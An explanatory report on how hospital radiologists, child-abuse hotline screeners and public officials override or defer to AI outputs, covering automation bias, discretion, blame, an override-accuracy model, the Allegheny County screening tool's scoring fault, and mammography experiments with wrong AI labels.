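# Professional override and correction of AI outputs in healthcare, education and public administration

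## Overrides, discretion and responsibility in professional work

Many professionals in hospitals, schools and public agencies now work with computer-generated results, such as risk scores for families, alerts about patients, marks for essays and draft replies to pupils. Most of these organisations say that the professional has the final word. How much say the professional has in practice depends on what happens when they think the result is wrong. Researchers in sociology, medicine, law and engineering psychology have each studied part of this question.

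Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe a case in a large American teaching hospital. A paediatric radiologist, Dr. D, was estimating a child's bone age, a measure of skeletal maturity that helps doctors decide whether to prescribe daily growth hormone injections. She compared the child's hand x-ray with the standard images in a textbook and put the age between 8 and 9. An AI tool had put it between 9 and 10, closer to 10. Dr. D checked the same x-ray against the same textbook again to find out why the estimates differed, learned nothing new, and kept her original estimate.

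### Terms

The figure the tool gave Dr. D is an *output*, a term for any score, alert, classification, draft or recommendation a system gives a professional. Her decision to depart from it is an *override*. It is a *corrective override* only if the output was wrong, and nothing in the reading room could show whether it was. The *override rate* is the share of all outputs that professionals override, rightly or wrongly. Every system also has a *default*, which is what happens if the professional does nothing. If the output takes effect unless somebody objects, agreeing requires no action, while disagreeing may require a written reason, a phone call or ten minutes the professional does not have.

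*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. In an error of commission, the professional follows wrong advice, such as by ordering a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it. In an error of omission, the professional misses something the system did not flag, such as a tumour on an unmarked scan. Omissions are harder to study because there is no mark to disagree with. Researchers have measured automation bias among radiologists reading mammograms. Drawing on earlier work, Ji (2026) notes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that overreliance and complacency can arise even when a person keeps formal authority.

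*Discretion* is the room that rules and managers leave professionals to judge individual cases. *Dimensions of Discretion* (Hupe, 2013) explores the term's various meanings in law and other disciplines. Professionals may be permitted to override an output without having the room to do so. For example, an official may have the legal power to reject a score but rarely use it because of their caseload, their manager or the form they have to complete.

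*Role clarity* means that everyone involved knows who decides, who may disagree and who must be told. It is easy to lose. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* reports that in Danish hospitals that used AI in imaging, responsibility became ambiguous when clinician and system produced a decision jointly. Clinicians often responded by making their own assessment before consulting the AI, to stay in charge of the judgement. The researchers want hospitals to define when and how clinicians may override the AI, and to reward prudent overrides.

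The physician-scientist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar go further and propose giving AI systems and radiologists separate jobs, as described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* lists three versions of the proposal. The AI might gather the patient's context and leave the interpretation to the radiologist; the radiologist might lead and have the AI draft the report; or the AI might handle routine cases alone and pass on the ambiguous ones. In the third version, no human sees the routine cases or can override the AI on them, so an organisation could define roles clearly and still lack a human check.

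*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to an employer, regulator, court or client and to bear its consequences. *Liability*, the legal responsibility to pay for harm, is one form of it. A teacher who must justify a grade to the head of the school is accountable even though nobody will sue.

### Who holds the task

Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) describes professions as competing for control over work. A profession has jurisdiction over a task when others accept its claim to be the right group to do it, and it makes that claim in law, before the public and in the workplace. Abstract knowledge supports the claim because it lets members of the profession redefine problems in their own terms and fend off competitors. Seen this way, an AI output competes with a profession's judgment on a task the profession regards as its own, and overriding that output is partly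 a way of asserting jurisdiction.

Some professions can defend such claims better than others. In *Accommodating Machine Learning Algorithms in Professional Service Firms*, Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring (2024) studied accountants and lawyers in England through 80 interviews and more than 800 media documents. They found that the professionals themselves controlled how machine learning entered their work. Ownership probably explains much of this control, since senior accountants and lawyers co-own their firms and can block changes they dislike. Nurses, teachers and welfare officers mostly work for organisations that choose the software for them.

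How professionals present AI outputs to others also affects their profession's standing. *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) describes research by Paul Leonardi and Virginia Leavell comparing two urban planning organisations in the western United States that used the same AI simulation software. At one, planners showed the public its forecasts in full detail, and people took the forecasts for reality and saw little need for planners. At the other, planners limited the detail, treated the model as subordinate to their own judgement, and kept their authority. Two organisations are too few to support a general rule, but the finding fits Abbott's account. It also suggests that professionals may have a motive to depart from outputs regardless of whether they are right, because a profession that always agrees with the software may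 find it hard to explain why anyone should pay for its services.

In public agencies, the tension is more between front-line staff and the rules. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky described public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and sanctions. For example, a welfare worker decides whether an applicant is employable, and a grants officer decides whether a student's parents really are unwilling to pay. Lipsky argued that such decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out" (quoted in Bovens and Zouridis, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, 2002). Scarce resources contribute to this as much as officials' freedom does. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens explain in *Automated Discretion* (2020) that no tax authority has the staff to check every return in full and no welfare office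 has time to examine every applicant's circumstances, so officials have to choose where to look.

Bovens and Zouridis then examined how computers affected that discretion, following the Dutch student grants office over several decades. In its early years, officials knew most of their applicants, sometimes telephoned them, and decided who got what. They did not always use this freedom well. Women could receive less than men on the ground that a girl could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department concluded that a student he saw arrive by car could afford to pay for an education. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officials, who were still formally responsible for every application, "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer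 proposed. Under a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided without an official's approval, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged an objection.

In Bovens and Zouridis's account, discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who decided how to define a vague term or turn a statute into a decision tree. The administrative court later rejected one of their choices, about students' travel expenses. Such a choice affects every applicant at once, and the person who makes it never meets any of them. Automation also had benefits. An official's prejudices could no longer influence a grant, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies where legal quality rose strongly once expert systems fully supported the decisions. Their other example, Dutch traffic fines, shows a drawback. A prosecutor could once reduce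 a fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this after the change to automated administrative fines in 1990.

Bovens and Zouridis confined their argument to large agencies that process thousands of cases under if-then rules, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Later research has confirmed it only in part. Zouridis and colleagues report that inspectors found ways to protect their discretion, and that in complex areas of law officials could still steer a result through the information they entered. An official who adjusts the data to get what seems the right answer has in effect overridden the system, though the override will not appear in any log. Automation has gone further in simpler areas. Computers decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and some 90 per cent of the 11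 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials saw only the tax returns that built-in fraud rules had picked out, so part of the discretion over a case now lies in deciding whether a human will see it.

### Checking, and taking the blame

The cases that software passes to people are rarely easy. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, which may be an arbitrary set of tasks with little support. Operators typically must monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, knowledge of how the plant behaves develops only through practice and feedback, and people are slow to recall what they rarely need. Operators therefore take over out of practice, when something has already gone wrong and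 the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Operators also find it hard to monitor automated systems. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log helps little, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that if managers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis a human should decide which of its results to accept. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She also cited an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway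 and checking the computer only added to their work.

The analogy between professionals and plant operators has limits. A radiologist who reads every image before looking at the software's marks stays in practice, whereas a tutor who approves drafts all day or an official who sees only flagged files is closer to Bainbridge's operator. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her notion of irony, a solution that increases the problem it should reduce, to the standard remedies of human factors engineering, such as training and procedures. A rule that a human must sign off every output could be an irony of this kind if it adds a signature but little checking.

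*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but a relief valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the gauge they relied on was misleading. Managors had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Newspapers blamed human error. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot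 handed over control to two junior pilots, who had mostly flown aircraft that pilots monitor more than they steer. One of them pulled the nose up when it needed to go down. The other tried to take over, but the controls didn't show either pilot what the other was doing. American coverage focused on the pilots. United States aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even as software took over more of the flying. In Elish's analysis, control had become more widely distributed without a matching change in responsibility.

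Elish agrees that the operators' actions made matters worse, and she accepts that societies have good reason to hold people rather than machines to account. Blame also does not always fall on the person nearest the failure. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and public blame fell on the computer and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and months of inquiry had already traced it to software before the press took up the story. The contrast suggests that a visible chance to intervene, even a poor one, is part of what exposes a person to blame. Elish studied press coverage and official reports, mostly American, rather than legal liability. Experiments with mock juries have since tested whom jurors blame when a radiologist disagreed with an AI system.

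The value of an opportunity to intervene depends heavily on whether the professional can question the output. The most detailed evidence on this comes from the hospital study that included Dr. D. Lebovitz and colleagues spent ten months, and more than 500 hours, observing 40 radiologists in three departments that each used a different AI tool. All three tools had strong published results, and none explained its outputs. In each department, the doctors formed their own view before looking at the tool's output, and the two differed in most of the cases observed.

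The lung specialists investigated those differences by zooming in on the spot the tool had marked, scrolling through neighbouring slices of the CT scan, changing the contrast and pulling up older scans. One of them, Dr. T, found three marks in places he had not flagged, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. The breast specialists mostly glanced at the marks and dismissed them. Each of them saw over 100 patients on a typical day and had less than three minutes for each. Dr. L said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." The bone-age readers had time to look again but little evidence to check. They had one x-ray and one textbook with images at one-year intervals, while the tool gave answers in years and months that none of them could have justified to a colleague.

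Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three influences on whether doctors interrogate an output: whether the tool reduces their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how rich their other evidence is. The study covered three departments in one well-funded hospital, and the departments differed in many respects, so it cannot show how much each influence matters. It also does not show that the breast specialists were wrong to ignore their tool, because the researchers lacked long-term results for the patients. Some ignored outputs may have been right. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague who examined the new images judged the area benign.

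*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should let medical practitioners see how a model reached its recommendation, so that they can decide whether to change their minds. The developers of the bone-age tool could have supplied a map of the areas of the x-ray that weighed most in the result, but the hospital's version did not include one. Lebovitz and colleagues favour such features but doubt that they are enough, since reading an explanation also takes time. The breast specialists had under three minutes, so they would probably have struggled to use one.

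### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose that doctors, teachers or officials do override. Whether the decisions get better is a matter of counting, and for a choice between two options the count is simple. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that professionals override, and *f* the share of right outputs that they override. With only two options, overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer and overriding a right output always gives a wrong one. The errors that remain are the wrong outputs left standing, *e* × (1 − *h*), plus the right outputs spoiled, *f* × (1 − *e*). That total is smaller than *e*, the error rate with no overrides at all, only if

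*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

In words, corrective overrides must outnumber mistaken ones. Take 1,000 cases in which the system gets 100 wrong, and two teams of professionals who review them:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong outputs overridden (*h*) | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Share of right outputs overridden (*f*) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Corrective overrides | 80 | 35 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 45 | 90 |
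| All overrides | 125 | 125 |
| Wrong outputs left standing | 20 | 65 |
| Final errors | 65 | 155 |

Teams A and B both override 12.5 per cent of outputs, but Team A cuts errors from 100 to 65, while Team B raises them from 100 to 155. Managers therefore cannot judge quality from the override rate alone. A low rate may mean that the system is accurate or that staff have stopped checking its outputs, while a high rate may mean that the system is bad or that professionals are protecting their authority.

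The condition also gets harder to meet as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If Team A used a system that was wrong in only 20 cases out of 1,000, and overrode right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, it would correct 16 of the 20 errors but spoil 49 of the 980 right answers. That would leave 53 errors, where the system alone would have made 20. Team A's overrides do more harm than good whenever the system's error rate is below about 5.9 per cent. People might override less as they came to trust a better system, but then Bainbridge's problem returns, and *h* may fall along with *f*.

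This model simplifies real decisions. Bone age is a number rather than a choice between two options, so Dr. D could have been right to reject the tool's figure and still have replaced it with a wrong one. Some errors also matter more than others, so even Team B is worth having if correcting a wrong output does more than about 2.6 times as much good as spoiling a right one does harm. Calculating *h* or *f* requires learning afterwards which outputs were wrong, which hospitals often find out late and welfare agencies and schools may never find out.

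### Four questions

The cases that follow, from child-abuse hotlines to aged care assessments, involve very different systems, and the same four questions apply to each.

The authority to change an AI output may belong to the professional who sees the case, a supervisor, or an appeals office that acts only when somebody complains. Sometimes only the team that maintains the software has that authority.

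The burden of overriding an AI output includes the time it takes, the written justification, a manager's disapproval, and the consequences for the professional if the override turns out to be wrong. This has to be weighed against the burden of agreeing, which is often close to zero because the AI output is the default.

Professionals may know things that the AI system does not. A caseworker may have heard something by telephone that is not recorded in any database, and a nurse may have seen the patient five minutes ago. A professional who has only the data the system already used, and less time to study it, has little chance of overriding wrong outputs more often than right ones.

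Responsibility for the result of a decision made with AI may fall on the professional, the employer, the agency that bought the system or the firm that built it. The party held responsible may not be the one that had the power to change the result.

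## Child-abuse hotline screeners and wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016, the call screeners who answer it have seen a computer-generated risk score before recommending whether the county should investigate a family. Until February 2019, a software fault made many of these scores wrong, and the screeners did not know. Researchers later obtained both the scores the screeners had seen and the scores they should have seen, which let them test whether professionals override wrong outputs more often than right ones in decisions about real families.

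### From the call to the score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse. Screeners decide whether to investigate the rest, which make up about four in five reports and mostly concern neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. The county investigates a little under half of these reports.

A screener takes the details from the caller, identifies everyone in the household and looks them up in the county's linked records, which cover earlier reports, foster care, arrests and other contact with county services. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The whole process, including a write-up for the supervisor, takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). Before 2016, screeners had the same records but little guidance on how to weigh them.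 Screeners in that period investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones, according to an April 2024 research summary from the county's Department of Human Services.

The first version of the tool predicted how likely each child was to be reported again and how likely the child was to be placed outside the home. It converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of cases, and displayed only the highest score in the family. If any child scored 18 or more for placement, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. The flag made investigation the default, but despite its name, a supervisor could still approve a dismissal. Overriding a flag was harder than overriding a low score, because a screener could recommend investigating a low-scoring case in the usual way but needed a supervisor's explicit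 agreement to dismiss a flagged one.

The investigators who visit the family never see the score. They have 60 days to finish the investigation and may open a case so that the family receives services or monitoring. In severe cases, a court can order the child's removal.

### A fault in the scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the fault. Some of the tool's queries to the county's databases wrongly returned zero, so the tool might score a family with several earlier reports as if there were none. The records stayed correct, and screeners could still open them.

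The study covered January 2015 to December 2017, 19 months before the launch and 17 after it. De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded reports without a score, reports the county was legally required to investigate, and families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports. For the period after the launch, they compared the *shown score*, which appeared on the screen, with the *assessed score*, which the model would have produced from correct data.

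If screeners had just followed the screen, reports with the same shown score would have had the same chance of being investigated, but their chances differed widely depending on the assessed score. Among reports with a shown score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60 per cent to investigation when the shown score was too low, and around 30 per cent when it was right or too high. Screeners did not simply ignore the tool either. After its launch, the share of reports investigated stayed at about 45 per cent overall, but rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports whose assessed score called for a flag.

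Scores that were too high made less difference. Screeners treated them much like correct scores, except at the top of the range. Of all reports with a mandatory flag, 66 per cent went to investigation, compared with 57 per cent of those with a wrong flag. Staff therefore followed most wrong flags, though they overrode them somewhat more often than flags in general.

That last comparison is fragile. In a later version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova counted only 41 wrongly flagged reports out of 932 flagged. If the first version had about as many wrong flags, the gap between 66 and 57 per cent is roughly four families.

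Of 10,946 reports after the launch, 53 per cent had a displayed score that was too low, 24 per cent had one that was too high, and only 22 per cent had exactly the right one. Most errors were small, and some arose because the county updated its records after the call. But of the 2,849 reports that should have carried a mandatory flag, 1,958 did not. The data therefore provide much more evidence about whether screeners catch a missing warning than about whether they resist a false one.

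### Corrective overrides

Fogliato and colleagues also changed their method. The first version mostly compared percentages, and the second used a regression, which estimates how several factors together affect the chance of an investigation. They held constant the assessed score, the month, the type of allegation and the individual screener, since some screeners are stricter than others, and tested whether an error in the shown score made any further difference.

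The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for reports with scores that were too low as for comparable reports with correct scores. That difference would raise a 50 per cent chance of investigation to about 63 per cent. Screeners who merely corrected for the error should have treated the two groups alike. The difference probably arose because the errors were not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other data about the case, which suggests that the families with too-low scores really were at higher risk than their assessed scores implied.

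Investigators' findings support this. When a report with a too-low score reached them, the odds that they opened or reopened a case were about 2.8 times those for comparable reports with correct scores. The investigators had not seen any score, so they were not simply agreeing with the tool. Screeners evidently made good use of other information, but the study cannot establish that they recognised particular scores as wrong.

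The second version is less favourable than the first on false flags. A wrong flag appeared to raise the chance of an investigation, and the investigations that followed seemed less likely to lead to a case. Neither estimate, based on 41 reports, met Fogliato and colleagues' strict threshold for statistical significance. They describe the pattern as a slight tendency towards automation bias.

Screeners may have dealt better with scores that were too low because correcting a low score took no special permission, while correcting a false flag did. The consequences of a mistake also differ. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) reports that screeners do not learn what became of the families they investigated or dismissed, except in very rare cases where a child died or nearly died. They therefore never find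 out that an investigation they recommended was unnecessary. This makes it sensible for a screener to lean towards investigating when in doubt, and a screener who does so would correct low scores more readily than high ones even without being any better at spotting them.

### Senior and junior screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether the good results depended on staff who had learned the job before the tool existed, as Bainbridge's argument about fading skills would imply. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this idea on 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed screeners as senior if they had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool's launch (11 people), and as junior if they had started after the launch and handled at least 300 (16 people). Another 49 were temporary staff.

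Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior screeners. With other features of the case held constant, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for a senior and 1.1 for a junior. Over the whole range from 1 to 20, the increase was about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Seniors were also more likely to investigate at any given score. At a score of 13, close to the average, the estimated chance of an investigation was about 6 percentage points lower for a junior than for a senior.

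Seniors and juniors hardly differed, however, in how they responded to wrong scores. When the shown score was too low and the report carried no flag, the chance of an investigation rose by about 14 percentage points for seniors and 15 for juniors. Screeners apparently did not need experience of working without the tool to make this kind of correction, at least within two years of the launch, when juniors still worked alongside people who had it. Some supervisors told the researchers that they assigned harder cases to seniors, which could account for part of the difference in how often the groups investigated. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of maltreatment, so they could not tell which group made better decisions.

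### What the screeners knew

Screeners had information that the score lacked, because they could see the correct records, which the faulty calculation had partly turned into zeros, and had heard the call. The first version of the tool did not use the allegation as a predictor, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the methodology report for the second version. The score summarised a family's history, and the screener had to combine it with what the caller said was happening now.

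GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) gives the example of a relative who reported that a couple's house was filthy, that both parents were using cocaine and that they had left their one-year-old son unsupervised. The records showed past drug problems. A worker who visited found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year and was at home full-time, and a father who had a job but said he was using drugs again. A model could detect the old drug problems from the records, but not the clean house, which counted in the parents' favour, or the father's admission, which counted against them.

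Screeners knew much less about the tool itself. Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed them and found that they did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted, according to the county's 2024 summary. Some reran the tool with slightly different entries to work this out, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Some also felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. The screeners had an unexplained output, but they also had time and rich evidence of their own. The bone-age readers and breast specialists in the hospital study by Lebovitz and colleagues each lacked some of this.

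An on-screen explanation of the score might have exposed the fault, because a screener who saw "earlier reports: 0" for a family with a long case file would have noticed the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that an explanation might also have done harm if screeners had trusted it and stopped opening the file.

Having information that a model lacks can also become a standing excuse for ignoring it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When a score differed from their own view, they said the model put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. Such objections are often correct, but caseworkers can raise them against any score, including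 an accurate one.

### Racial disparities with and without overrides

About 13 per cent of the county's residents are Black, but roughly half of the reports left to screeners' discretion involve a Black child. Critics feared that a model trained on such records would widen the gap. Whether it did depends partly on the baseline used to judge the present system.

Fogliato and colleagues compared it with the screeners' decisions before the launch and with a hypothetical system in which the county automatically investigated the same share of reports, choosing those with the highest scores.

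| Who decides | Reports with a Black child investigated | Other reports investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

On these figures, human judgement kept the gap well below what the tool alone would have produced, but adding the tool to human judgement did not change the gap. Screeners kept it smaller because they also relied on other information, and so followed the score less closely for everyone, not because they treated scores differently by race. The calculation for the tool alone may understate the gap because it used the faulty scores. Cheng and Chouldechova found that scores were more often too high for white children than for Black children, so correct scores would probably have widened the gap.

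Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues also found that workers reduced the disparity compared with the tool alone, in the separate study that the GroupLens post describes. But Logan Stapleton, one of the researchers, said of the tool in a 2022 news investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website, "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families."

Rittenhouse and colleagues disagree. They call the comparison with the tool alone purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compare decisions before and after the tool's launch. Using almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019, they estimate that the tool reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children by 31 per cent, or 3.3 percentage points from a starting gap of 10.9. Among reports with the same risk score, the reduction was 48 per cent. The gap in removals from home within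 three months also shrank by about half, although that estimate is less certain.

The largest change came among the highest scores, where the racial gap in investigations fell by 65 per cent. In most of these cases, investigation is the default and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore credit a rule that discourages overrides, while Fogliato and colleagues credit the screeners' freedom to depart from the score. Both could be right, because among families with equally high scores, a strong default leaves screeners less room to treat Black and white families differently. But across all families, more of the high scores belong to Black children, so following the score everywhere would widen the overall gap.

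The before-and-after results are harder to reconcile. Rittenhouse and colleagues had far more reports over a longer period, and they avoided the fault by recalculating every score with a later version of the model. Fogliato and colleagues' estimate for flagged Black children points in the same direction but is too imprecise to add much support. However, Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly figures show that the overall gap narrowed in 2016 and then widened again, and that the reduction lasted only among the highest scores. Their 2023 draft also put the overall reduction at 19 per cent rather than 31. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who wrote the paper with Rittenhouse, helped to build the tool under contract to the county, which they disclose.

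Two county-commissioned evaluations by Stanford researchers do not settle the matter. The first found no "large or consistent" racial differences in the tool's effects, as Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) reports. The second, summarised in Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), estimated that the gap in investigations had fallen by 32 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant, and the study period included the pandemic and several policy changes. The evidence seems to support a reduction among the highest-scoring families fairly well, but not a lasting overall reduction.

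A smaller gap is an improvement only if the decisions are no worse. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a dismissed report as a missed case if a child entered foster care within six months. The rate of missed cases fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent for reports involving Black children and from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent for those involving white children. Investigations that did not lead to foster care also became slightly less common overall, though more common among reports with the highest scores.

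### How far the result carries

The fault was unusually easy to work around because it affected the calculation but not the records, so a screener who read the file had better information than the model used. Often the error is in the records instead. If a past caseworker wrongly recorded a parent as violent, the score and the file will contain the same error, and only somebody who knows the family can correct it. The scores also remained informative. Among reports that should have carried a mandatory flag, only about a tenth had a score that was wrong by more than five points, so many of the families with missing flags still had high scores.

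The working conditions were favourable too. Screeners had about half an hour for each call and access to hundreds of data items, and those already in the job before the tool launched had received three hours of training on it. Their supervisors were also willing to disagree with the tool, and overrode about a quarter of mandatory flags in an earlier study cited in the county's 2024 summary. Officials in Polish job centres had the same formal power but rarely used it.

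A more basic limit is that no one in these studies observed maltreatment directly. A "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model would have predicted with correct data, and that prediction may be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger. The override arithmetic in the previous section does not apply directly here, because screeners may have good reason to dismiss a correctly flagged report, such as a trivial allegation or a family that is already getting help. Whether investigators opened a case is a better test because they did not know the score, but that outcome is available only for families that screeners chose to investigate. Removal from home depends on decisions by a court and an agency, and a family that the agency watches closely has more chances to lose a child.

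A trial in Colorado came closer to measuring harm. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a pre-registered field experiment that randomised whether workers could see a family's score from a similar tool. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries, apparently because workers could concentrate on other important details of the allegation. The trial supports giving workers a score while leaving the decision to them, but it does not isolate the value of overrides because it had no group in which the score alone determined the decision.

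### The tool since 2024

At the end of 2018, the county replaced the first version of the tool, which had produced the wrong scores. It has since stopped predicting new reports, because a family can be reported many times without serious abuse or neglect. The model now predicts only whether a court will remove the child within two years. Since the second version, it has also used the allegation as a predictor, so the score now partly reflects information that only the screener used to consider.

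The county's April 2024 summary sets out the rules that followed. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol", and the default is to dismiss the report. Supervisors can override both defaults and, according to the county, do so regularly. A screener can investigate a low-risk report without special approval, but a low score, which once left the decision open, now comes with a recommendation to dismiss the report in some families. This matters because the studies of the fault found that screeners did best when they investigated families whose scores were too low, and they did so before the low-risk default existed.

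In October 2026 the county's website still described the tool as in use to support professional judgement. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The county's analytics page says, more accurately, that the score predicts a foster care placement. The difference affects overrides, because a supervisor who thinks the score measures harm will find it harder to justify dismissing a report than one who knows it predicts a court's decision.

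Most changes since 2024 have happened outside the hotline. Rittenhouse and colleagues published their study in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* in July 2026. That month, *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), published by an advocacy newsletter that opposes such tools, reported that the federal government was offering $6 million for child welfare agencies to pilot predictive analytics, including at hotline intake. It also reported that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by the Allegheny tool, open since 2022, had produced no public findings.

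## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

Radiologists who read screening mammograms mostly have the same information as the AI system, unlike the call screeners in Allegheny County, so it is less obvious what their disagreement with it adds. But researchers can measure the results better than in child protection, because biopsies and later diagnoses eventually reveal most cancers.

### The reading task

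In Germany's national breast screening programme, each woman has two x-ray images taken of each breast. Two radiologists read the images independently (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). If either finds them suspicious, the two discuss them with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. About 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. Some cancers found between screening rounds, called *interval cancers*, were already visible on the earlier images.

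AI can enter this routine at several points. The software may show its marks or a proposed category as soon as the radiologist opens the images, or only after the radiologist has recorded an opinion. It may filter examinations by tagging the least suspicious as normal, or by determining whether one or two radiologists read each one. A *safety net* prompts a second look only when a radiologist passes as normal an examination that the AI rates as highly suspicious. The AI may also count as one of the readers, with the examinations it flags going straight to the consensus conference.

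The design also determines who can override the AI. A radiologist who disagrees with a proposed category can enter another one, but only the consensus panel can dismiss a flag from an AI reader.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, they saw a BI-RADS category supposedly assigned by an AI system. The categories were correct for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

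| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the label was right | Correct when the label was wrong | Correct on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Great | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column combines the other two results for 28 right labels and 12 wrong ones. A radiologist who accepted every label would have scored 70 per cent, more than the two less experienced groups did. On average, an inexperienced radiologist corrected about two of the 12 wrong labels and replaced about six of the 28 right ones with a wrong category.

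The experiment is good evidence that a label can sway even experienced radiologists, but its figures do not show how often this happens in a clinic. The radiologists never read the images without labels, so the fall from 80 to 20 per cent is a difference between two sets of images, and nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. They also had to match the exact category, so choosing 4 instead of 5 counted as an error, although in ordinary German screening either category sends the case to the consensus conference. The labels were wrong much more often than those of a usable product would be, each radiologist worked without a second reader, and no patient depended on the answer. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) also shows how small the most experienced group was.

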